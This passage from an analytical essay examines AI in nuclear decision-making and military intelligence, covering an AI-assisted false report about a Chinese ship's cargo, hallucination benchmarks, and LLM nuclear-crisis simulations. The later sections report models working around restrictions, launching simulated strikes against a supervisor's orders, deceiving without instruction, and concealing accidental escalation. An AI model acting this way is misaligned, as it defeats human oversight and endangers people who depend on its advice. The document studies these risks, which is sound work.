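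Hays suggests letting cleared operators flag and correct a system's outputs, with a permanent history of the changes, as on Wikipedia. That seems well suited to peacetime assessments and target lists. During an alarm nobody would have time to make edits, so the design of the screen matters more. Hays wants it to show leaders the trade-offs between several courses of action, leaving time to consider diplomatic ones. In the imagined crisis, two rules might have been enough to prevent the mistake: the screen must always show waiting as an option, and it must always show radar and satellite results separately. An inspector could check either rule by looking at the screen.

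He also wants systems to explain their assessments in steps a commander can follow, though he admits this gets harder as AI becomes more capable. An explanation helps only if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. An officer might be less likely to question a wrong assessment if it came with a persuasive but false explanation than if it came as a bare number.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold a "fail-safe review" that takes AI into account. In such a review, a country looks for ways its own weapons could go off by accident, by mistake or without authority. The proposal is attractive because a government can do this alone, in secret and out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. But because the review could be secret, other countries would have to take the government's word that it was thorough.

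Most of these ideas would be hard for rivals to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, which engineers can change an hour after inspectors leave. No nuclear power is likely to show an enemy the network that carries its launch orders, because the enemy would learn how to attack it. Foreign observers at an exercise could confirm that two officers have to turn keys, but not that the officers had judged the warning for themselves.

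A promise not to automate the launch can survive without much verification, since each government has its own reasons to keep it. Limits on AI advice are more fragile, because if American commanders suspect that Chinese officers are getting their assessments two minutes sooner, they will want equally fast ones, whatever the two presidents have agreed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as already racing. Shanahan warns that even the appearance of reducing human oversight could alarm a rival. That gives governments some reason to publish what they will not let AI do, even if nobody can fully check it.

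Hays mentions hotlines between AI systems as one possible agreement. But he also warns that opaque systems on opposite sides could set off each other's alarms, and a direct line would give them another way to do so. It would be easier to agree that people on each side must tell their counterparts about false alarms, and neither side would have to reveal any software. In June 1980, for example, a short call to Moscow could have explained why American bomber crews were starting their engines.

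## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, and how often current models err

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they had an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had written it with the help of an AI chatbot. Officials discovered this shortly before the operation, when military aircraft were already in the air. The chatbot was an ordinary decision-support tool with no control over weapons and no authority to give orders, but its mistake still nearly led US forces to board the ship.

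### What CNN reported

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. The fullest summary is *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

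Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft had taken off. According to the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), unnamed officials "dug deeper" only just before the planned operation and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with the discovery, but it appears to misread the same passage, which mentions the analyst only as the report's author.

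The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had distributed the report, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Other news organisations repeated the story within hours, but they relied on the same four people, so their articles are not additional evidence.

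The chatbot is also unidentified. It could have been a commercial or government-developed system, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Since it drew on classified intercepts, it was probably running on a government network, whoever made the underlying model.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It might have invented an item that was not on the manifest, which would be a hallucination in the strict sense. It might instead have connected the ship with an intercept about a different one, or mistaken an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one, as a human analyst could also do. Each of these errors would need a different fix. Even the senators who later demanded an investigation wrote only of a "potential" hallucination.

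### From the manifest to the aircraft

Whatever the mistake was, a fairly simple check could have caught it at several points, starting with the chatbot's answer. A well-designed system would have shown which line of the manifest or which intercept supported the identification, and how uncertain it was. Some uncertainty is normal because many parts for a nuclear programme are "dual-use", meaning that the same valve or pump can also go into a chemical plant. Smugglers also lie on manifests, so an innocent description does not prove that the cargo is harmless.

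The analyst could then have checked the evidence. A large cargo ship's manifest may have thousands of entries, so it makes sense to search it with software. But checking one suspicious entry takes far less time than reading them all, if the software shows where it is. If the analyst could not tell what the item was, a specialist in nuclear equipment might have known. Automation bias may explain why the error went unnoticed, but so might a deadline or a lack of expertise. CNN's sources warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking.

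A supervisor should have stopped the report before it circulated. American intelligence standards require analysts to describe their sources, separate evidence from judgement and state their confidence. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An officer who receives a properly formatted report tends to assume that someone spent hours on it and that someone else reviewed it. AI can produce the format in seconds, so it is no longer good evidence of that work. The label that Shanahan proposed for AI-assisted nuclear assessments would have helped, because readers would have known to ask what the analyst had checked. CNN reported that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

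Finally, the operation's planners could have asked for confirmation from a source independent of the chatbot, such as port records or another agency's knowledge of the exporter. Officers rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 in a similar way, by comparing their screens with the sensors. In 2026, somebody went back to the underlying intelligence only after the aircraft had left.

The delay may have been partly because the claim was believable. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article opposed to AI targeting, cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 and seized Chinese-made parts thought to be bound for Iran's missile programme. An officer who knew of that operation had some reason to believe a similar report a few months later. Petrov distrusted his warning in 1983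 partly because an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. A false report that matches what officers expect is less likely to raise such doubts, and a model trained on human writing may be especially likely to produce one.

AI can also increase the number of false reports while making each assessment more accurate. In an invented example, a team without AI examines 50 ships a month and wrongly flags 2% of them, or one ship. With AI, it examines 2,000 and wrongly flags 0.5%, or ten ships. The team will probably find more real smugglers, but its commanders will receive ten times as many false reports. If nobody adds reviewers, each report will get less attention.

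### Whether oversight worked

Officials caught the mistake in time, and the ship continued its voyage. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* therefore calls the incident "merely a misuse of resources". One of CNN's sources was much more alarmed, saying that the report "almost started a war."

That was probably an exaggeration. The United States has been wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo before, without AI. In 1993 American officials accused the container ship *Yinhe* of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with American experts present and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not come close to war. The 2026 plan was more dangerous because it involved an armed boarding during a war, and a shot fired by either side could have killed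 someone. Even if a sailor had died, it would have taken several more decisions to start a war between nuclear powers.

Nobody has explained why the officials looked at the report again, and whether oversight worked depends largely on the reason. If the military always reviews the underlying intelligence before a boarding, its last safeguard worked as intended, but if one officer happened to be curious, the military was lucky.

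The failure of the earlier checks is worrying in either case. If the analyst, the supervisor and the first planners each independently catch 70% of errors, only about one error in 37 will get past all three. An error that gets through therefore suggests that the checks are much weaker than that, or that many errors are entering the system. CNN's sources said that similar AI mistakes had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. But a leaked near miss is little evidence of how often this happens, because neither the errors that analysts correct at their desks nor the ones that nobody notices make the news.

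The officials also had time to check the report. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day, and an aircraft can easily find it again. Waiting a day would have done very little harm, so the decision to send the aircraft first is harder to defend.

A nuclear alarm would leave no time for such a delay. An officer with a few minutes to judge a warning cannot recheck the previous month's intelligence reports. If one of them contained a false claim that Russia was moving its missiles out of their bases, it would already have influenced how likely he thought an attack was. Using AI for background intelligence is therefore risky even though nobody has to act on the reports at once, and someone has to check them when they arrive.

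### AI in the war with Iran

The chatbot was a small part of the military's use of AI in the war. The best-known system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and helps military staff find possible targets. No published account connects it with the report on the Chinese ship.

Olson's *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how exactly?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command also used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran. Hours earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the model. These uses are compatible with Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons as long as people choose the targets.

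In January 2026 Hegseth announced the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. It covers everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. This argument is good when the target is a missile launcher that may drive away within the hour, but much weaker when it is a cargo ship.

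The department also has principles that require its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. The ship report lacked traceability, at least in practice, because the officers who received it apparently did not know that AI had helped to write it.

AI's part in the strike on the school in Minab is less certain. A letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July gives a reported death toll of at least 175 and demands the military's full investigation. In September three other senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish this. Central Command was using AI to identify targets during the war, but that does not show that AI selected the school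 or that anyone relied on its recommendation.

If the reports are right, the mistake came from old data rather than a hallucination. A model can read a database perfectly and still recommend the wrong building because the database is years out of date. Checking its answer against the database would not catch the error, because the two would agree. Someone would have to look at a recent picture of the site. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because American maps and databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. AI speeds up targeting, so staff may approve more targets in a day than anyone can check against new pictures.

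Warner, Reed and Coons want inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, to examine both incidents and find out whether there were others the public has not heard about. The search for other incidents is the most useful request, because two cases cannot show how common such failures are. The senators also want standards that ensure no circulated intelligence report contains an AI-generated error, which no standard can do, just as none can prevent all human errors. A more realistic rule would require a second person to check the evidence behind any AI-assisted report before forces act on it.

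People on Iran's side also used AI. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to build software for tracking American naval forces from public information, such as the identification signals that ships broadcast. The user also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. Such software can also make mistakes, and an Iranian commander who trusted a wrong position might attack a neutral vessel.

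### How often current models guess

A chatbot that does not recognise an item of cargo can admit it or make something up. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, to measure how often models make up an answer when they do not know it. The firm published the result for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the results for the other three models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

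| Model | Guessed, among questions it could not answer correctly | Wrong answers as a share of all answers given, if it knew 60% of the facts (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 3% |

The firm calls the first figure the "hallucination rate". Of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, it is the percentage to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

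How often a user receives a wrong answer depends on the model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share *h* of the rest (its hallucination rate), it gives wrong answers to (1 − *a*) × *h* of all questions. At a hallucination rate of 59%, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly is wrong on about 24% of all questions, and one that answers 95% correctly is wrong on about 3%. The table uses an invented accuracy of 60% for all four models, so the differences in its last column come only from their hallucination rates.

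The comparison between models is also rough. Each model's rate is based only on the questions it failed, so the sets of questions differ, and a model that knows more will tend to fail harder questions. The firm also tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, a setting that lets a model do more computation before it answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon only at high effort. Still, a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in how readily the models guess, and a military buyer could ask for one that guesses less.

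How a model behaves when it does not know an answer matters more in intelligence work than in a general knowledge quiz, because much of that work concerns facts that are not in any model's training data, such as what a particular ship carried in a particular week. But the test measures what a model can recall, whereas the analyst's chatbot also had documents to consult. A model's tendency to guess about obscure facts may not indicate how accurately it reads a manifest. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot, so the table also cannot show how prone it was to guessing.

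Declining is not always the right response either. Intelligence analysts have to make judgements from incomplete evidence, so a model that declined every uncertain question would be of little use to them. The most helpful answer about the cargo might have been that an entry was probably an industrial pump but could conceivably have a nuclear use, and that the manifest alone was not enough to settle the matter. AA-Omniscience does not measure whether a model can express uncertainty that well.

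The Pentagon could run a more relevant test with old manifests from ships whose cargo inspectors later verified. Most of these ships should have carried nothing suspicious, as is true of most ships. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 innocent manifests without a false accusation to show with 95% confidence that the model's false-accusation rate was below one in 1,000. Testing that many is manageable, unlike running the trials needed for a system that launches missiles. Engineers should also test analysts using the model under normal deadlines, since the analyst was supposed to catch its mistakes.

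### Models that work around restrictions

As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot in the ship case did what the analyst asked, but did it badly. Models also sometimes do things that nobody authorised. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

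Such behaviour would matter more if the military replaced chatbots with AI agents. The analyst in the ship case had to ask the question, request the report and pass it on, and could have checked the manifest at any step. An agent with access to the same databases and the military's message system could write and send the report before anyone read it. An instruction to wait for approval would be weak protection against a model that sometimes works around restrictions. It would be safer to give the agent no access to the message system, so that a person has to send the report.

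## Language models playing leaders in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the ship case got a fact wrong, but a model could also get every fact right and still give reckless advice. Since 2024, researchers have tested for this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the best-known study in February 2026. News outlets soon reported that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of his games. That is close to what he found, but the figure may include some threats and accidents, and the game's rules rewarded escalation.

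Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He is concerned about decision support, where models already advise human strategists.

### How the game worked

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. The games took 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

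The two states are fictional but plainly resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has a young, Harvard-educated president and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta has an unpredictable premier of humble origins, 347 warheads and a much bigger army. They clash in one of seven scenarios, which include a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government.

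On each turn, a player chooses one of 30 options, arranged like the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, ending in complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Eleven run from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The last ten are nuclear. Payne gave every option a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Announcing that one is considering nuclear weapons scores 125, a battlefield strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000.

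Both players move at the same time. A model first assesses the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it writes a public signal of what it intends and chooses an action, which may not match the signal.

Once a player picks a nuclear option, there is a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program moves the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only that player learns that it was an accident.

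In one of the mineral games, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude when the fifteenth and last turn began. Whoever held more territory at the end would win everything. Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had done what it said it would for five turns, choosing major conventional operations each time, and predicted the same again. GPT-5.2 reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It wrote that using a nuclear weapon was extremely dangerous, but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it chose a limited nuclear strike. The program then shifted territory towards the player with the higher-scoring action, and GPT-5.2 won.

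According to the paper's fullest account of the rules, players see each other's signals only on the following turn. A threat made on the last turn therefore can't deter anyone, and nothing GPT-5.2 signalled on that turn could have warned Claude.

### Threats, battlefield use and attacks on cities

All three models made nuclear threats in almost every game. They used battlefield weapons in most games, but only one model ever chose to attack cities.

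| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games in which at least one side reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Counted as battlefield use or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat against cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear attack (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% (both accidents) | Three attacks in all, one deliberate |

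The 95% figure is confusing because Payne uses it for two results. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the level he counts as battlefield use in 95% of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the first result in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne. Axios reported only the second.

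Both figures can be right, since each means 20 games out of 21, and the results for individual models fit. GPT-5.2 failed to reach the signalling level once in 14 appearances (its game against itself counts as two), so both sides reached it in the other 20 games. The only game without battlefield use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

That count still covers more than nuclear use. It includes any move that scored 450 or more, and two of those moves, at 850 and 950, are worded as threats. Payne mentions three occasions on which a player threatened the other's cities before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games in which nobody ever fired one, the true figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%. Accidents may also have inflated the count, since they could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons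 into a nuclear strike, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. Payne doesn't report how many games would have stayed below 450 without them.

A percentage of games is also a poor measure of how often the models chose these weapons. With two players per game, the 329 turns included about 650 moves. Payne counts 28 moves at 450 or above before the last turn of a game. Even if both players had also made such a move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all moves.

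Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a first-strike scenario. The other two happened in games where GPT-5.2 had chosen a "final nuclear warning" (950) and several battlefield strikes (725), and accidents raised both to 1,000. Some of Payne's footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, which contradicts his main text. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his short account, correctly describes the attacks as two accidents and one deliberate choice.

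Two other findings are worrying however one interprets the 95% figure. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. And after the 46 accidents, no model told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider it. Some models wrote privately that the accident might help them by making them look dangerous. Their opponents generally took the accidents for deliberate aggression. During the false alarm of June 1980, when American bombers were starting their engines, it would have been bad to have an adviser that saw an advantage in leaving Moscow to guess why.

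The threats did not work very well either. The opponent backed off 25% of the time after a nuclear move of any kind. For actual nuclear use, Payne gives the figure as 18% in one place and 14% (four of 28 cases) in another.

### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it passively signalled restraint and acted accordingly, and its opponents came to treat escalation as safe. Its highest move in a typical game rose from 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, to 900 when there was a deadline. It reached the level Payne counts as battlefield use in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight deadline games.

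In one of those games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns while the two governments fought for survival. Gemini then forecast an all-out conventional mobilisation, reasoning that its opponent feared Gemini's larger nuclear force. Instead, on turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an attack on cities.

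Claude's record, by contrast, fell from six wins in six games to two in six, partly because GPT-5.2 beat it in all three of their deadline games.

GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against other models, and all six of its wins came in games with a deadline. If the wins had been spread at random across the twelve games, this would happen about 3% of the time. The change in its behaviour is better evidence than its wins, because it appeared in every deadline game, including the two it lost.

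It is less clear that the deadline caused the change, because Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without one. The deadline games were also the ones in which the instructions warned of an imminent nuclear attack, the destruction of the government or a major strategic defeat. The most useful exception is the mineral race, where the loser faced only economic and technological decline. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even though its instructions said that survival required striking first. Those rounds would offer a more direct comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

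If the effect is real, it matters a great deal for missile warning, where every decision has a deadline. Payne and Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher, raised the problem of missile alerts and other very short timelines, according to TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. A buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only on slow crises would have found it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might have installed it for use in fast ones.

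The instructions in these games set a deadline that ruled out a later chance to recover, but GPT-5.2 could still reason as long on turn 19 as on turn 1. An officer who tells a model that the president must act within six minutes or lose the silo missiles is giving it a similar instruction, perhaps without realising it. He could add that submarines will be able to retaliate tomorrow, which is true and tells the model that there will be a later chance to respond. Nobody has shown that adding this would change the model's advice, but it would be easy to test.

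### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, the player whose move scores higher on the ladder gains territory, and a territorial lead of five points wins outright. The victory conditions do not include deaths. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both players choose an all-out attack on the same turn, so a player who alone destroys the other's cities can win by doing so. Players lose forces when they fight, and nuclear weapons cause heavy losses on both sides, but a player can weigh those losses against territory gained.

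The models did not see the scores on the ladder, but their responses reflected the goal of the game. In one game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead and wrote that it was "close to total victory".

Under such rules, last-minute nuclear use is a sensible gamble. Suppose defeat is worth 0 and victory 1, and a player who is certain to lose can try a nuclear strike that wins with probability *q* and otherwise leads to mutual destruction, which is worth −*D*. The strike is worthwhile if *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *D*. If destruction is no worse than any other defeat, *D* is 0 and even a tiny chance of winning justifies the strike. The game sets *D* close to 0. A real leader's *D* is enormous, and even a *D* of 100 would justify a strike only if *q* were above 99%.

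Under another rule, a threat against cities has little effect on territory until somebody has fired a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this to separate talk from commitment, but it also gives players who want such threats to count a reason to fire first.

The rules also help explain the refusal to concede. A concession scores below every other move, so it gives up territory and brings nothing in return. Real leaders can trade a concession for something, as Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but Payne's players had no way to make a binding deal.

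In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran something close to an experiment on the causes of escalation. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the researchers gave one side new battlefield nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war without any demonstrations. In the third, the researchers gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis soon escalated to the use of nuclear weapons.

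League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation, but they acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to separate the effect of the objective from that of the open-ended moves. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a simulation, which its author ran hundreds of times, with results broadly consistent with their suspicion. First use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war, well before the country was collapsing.

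Others attribute the models' escalation to their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private meetings, which are absent from the training data.

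Payne's results suggest that neither explanation is enough. GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game but behaved very differently under a deadline, so training alone can't account for its nuclear strikes. But in the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at signalling for 40 turns, while a game between Claude and Gemini under the same rules reached threats against cities. The models also stopped escalating at different points, and Claude never went above 850, although the rules would often have rewarded it for doing so.

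It may not matter much to a military buyer which explanation is right. Officers who consult a model in a war will usually give it an objective, often to win. If that is enough to make the model recommend using nuclear weapons, the finding reflects the wording of the question more than the character of AI, but it is still a reason to be careful with the answers.

### Role-play, and how people would play

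Nobody knows whether the models treated the crisis as more than a story, and Payne did not test this. He gave the players names like Premier Beta and described their personalities, so some of the behaviour he attributes to the models may come from these roles. He calls Gemini "The Madman" because it kept presenting its unpredictability as a strategy. But the instructions told any model playing Beta that the premier was unpredictable, and one of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's approach came from Claude, playing Beta in a game against itself.

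Payne's defence is that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is fair evidence that the script did not determine everything, but it does not show that the models would behave the same way if they treated the deaths as real. The bias could run in either direction, since a model that recognises a game might have no particular reason for restraint, while one that suspects a safety test might act more cautiously than usual. A better test would give a model the same decision twice, once as a game and once as a realistic request from a staff officer, and compare the answers.

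Models can also reproduce historical events instead of reasoning about the situation they are given. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening on the map. A model trained on accounts of the Cuban missile crisis might likewise repeat that history when the simulated leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, although the crisis would then probably end peacefully, as the real one did.

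The sample is small. Even if the 21 games were independent, a result of 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. The games were not fully independent, because the same three models were matched repeatedly in the same few scenarios. Payne acknowledges the problem and has published his code and results, so anyone can run more games. More games with the same models and rules would narrow the range but would not show whether the rules were fair.

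Payne's study has no comparison group of people playing under the same rules. He writes that the taboo against nuclear use, which leaders have kept since 1945, finds little reflection in the models' reasoning, but he is comparing models in a game with people in real life. League and Dawson note that wargames also give human players an unrealistic bias towards action. In the scenario from Jacquelyn Schneider's war games, about a fifth or fewer of the groups with hacking ability launched a nuclear attack, but the rules were different, so the gap between those groups and Payne's models may be due as much to the games as to the players. Payne's result would be a strong warning about the models if 10% of generals used a nuclear weapon in his game, but it would mostly reflect the game if 80% did.

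Max Lamparth and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024, with older models. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, players first decided how to use a new AI-guided weapon, then how to respond after it misfired and killed or injured Chinese personnel. The researchers varied details such as the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a blog post by skyresearch that is critical of Payne, reports that they recruited 214 national security experts and gave the same choices to language models.

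In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the milder original wording, which is that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and shift significantly when the scenario changes. Payne also reports that the models failed to capture meaningful differences between kinds of opponent. That would be a serious weakness in a tool like the one Peters wants, which is meant to predict how particular Chinese leaders would react.

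Panda and Reddie object to calling these simulations wargames when no people take part, because wargames exist to study human judgement. They argue that such simulations provide data about language models but little evidence of how human leaders would fight a nuclear war. They are right about that, but an officer deciding whether to consult a model needs data about language models.

### The first experiments and a cheap remedy

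Much of the recent work builds on a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack, and the researchers scored every action for escalation on a scale from −2 to 60. They tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an unfinished version of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2) and three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each simulation ten times.

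All five models escalated at the start, and they tended to build up arms. Escalation was less common than peaceful behaviour, though, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The unfinished GPT-4 escalated the most, and it was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Payne thinks the same kind of training may explain GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a deadline can overcome the effect of that training.

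The study's results were consistent with earlier research. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) mentions a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether users without technical training could reduce the escalation. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and added fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

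| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Under one point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also reduced the number of nuclear actions to zero, but the unmodified model had taken only about six in ten games (0.08 for each of eight countries per game). Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature.

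The results do show that some of the alarming behaviour came from careless settings. Telling a model to think about avoiding escalation reduced it much more than giving the model facts about escalation. But a model can be expected to de-escalate when its user asks it to, and a user who wants an aggressive plan can presumably push it the other way. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so an adviser that always recommended restraint would have got an excellent escalation score even in the games that GPT-5.2 lost.

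The remedy may not work for the deadline problem either. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps if nuclear attacks are rare, unlikely choices, as they seem to have been in Rivera's game. But GPT-5.2's last-turn strikes followed from pages of reasoning about certain defeat. If a strike was already its most likely answer, a lower temperature would make the model strike more consistently. Elbaum and Panter tested each change in ten games with one small model, and they call for tests on other models.

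### Acting without permission

Payne's players had the authority to launch, so a model that used a nuclear weapon was making a bad decision but not disobeying anyone. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu et al., 2025) studied disobedience by testing 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, as agents under a human supervisor. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against the supervisor's commands, some deceived without being told to, and models with better reasoning were not safer.

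The same article concludes from such experiments that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries deployed these models. That goes too far, because a disobedient model can launch a weapon only if somebody has connected it to a launcher. Governments can agree not to do that, even if inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. The experiments are a good argument against relying on instructions as the safeguard. They have less bearing on a model that can only display text to an officer, though such a model could still do damage by deceiving the officer about what the radar data showed.

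All the models named in these studies are now out of date. The GPT-6 generation, for example, has since replaced GPT-5.2. League and Dawson's games, described in September 2026, are the closest thing to a recent check on Payne's findings, but they do not name the models they used. A useful rerun would put current models through the same scenario with and without a deadline, and with and without an order to win, and have experienced officers play it too. League and Dawson estimate that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while human teams would need months for a few dozen.

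## Whether models give the same nuclear advice twice

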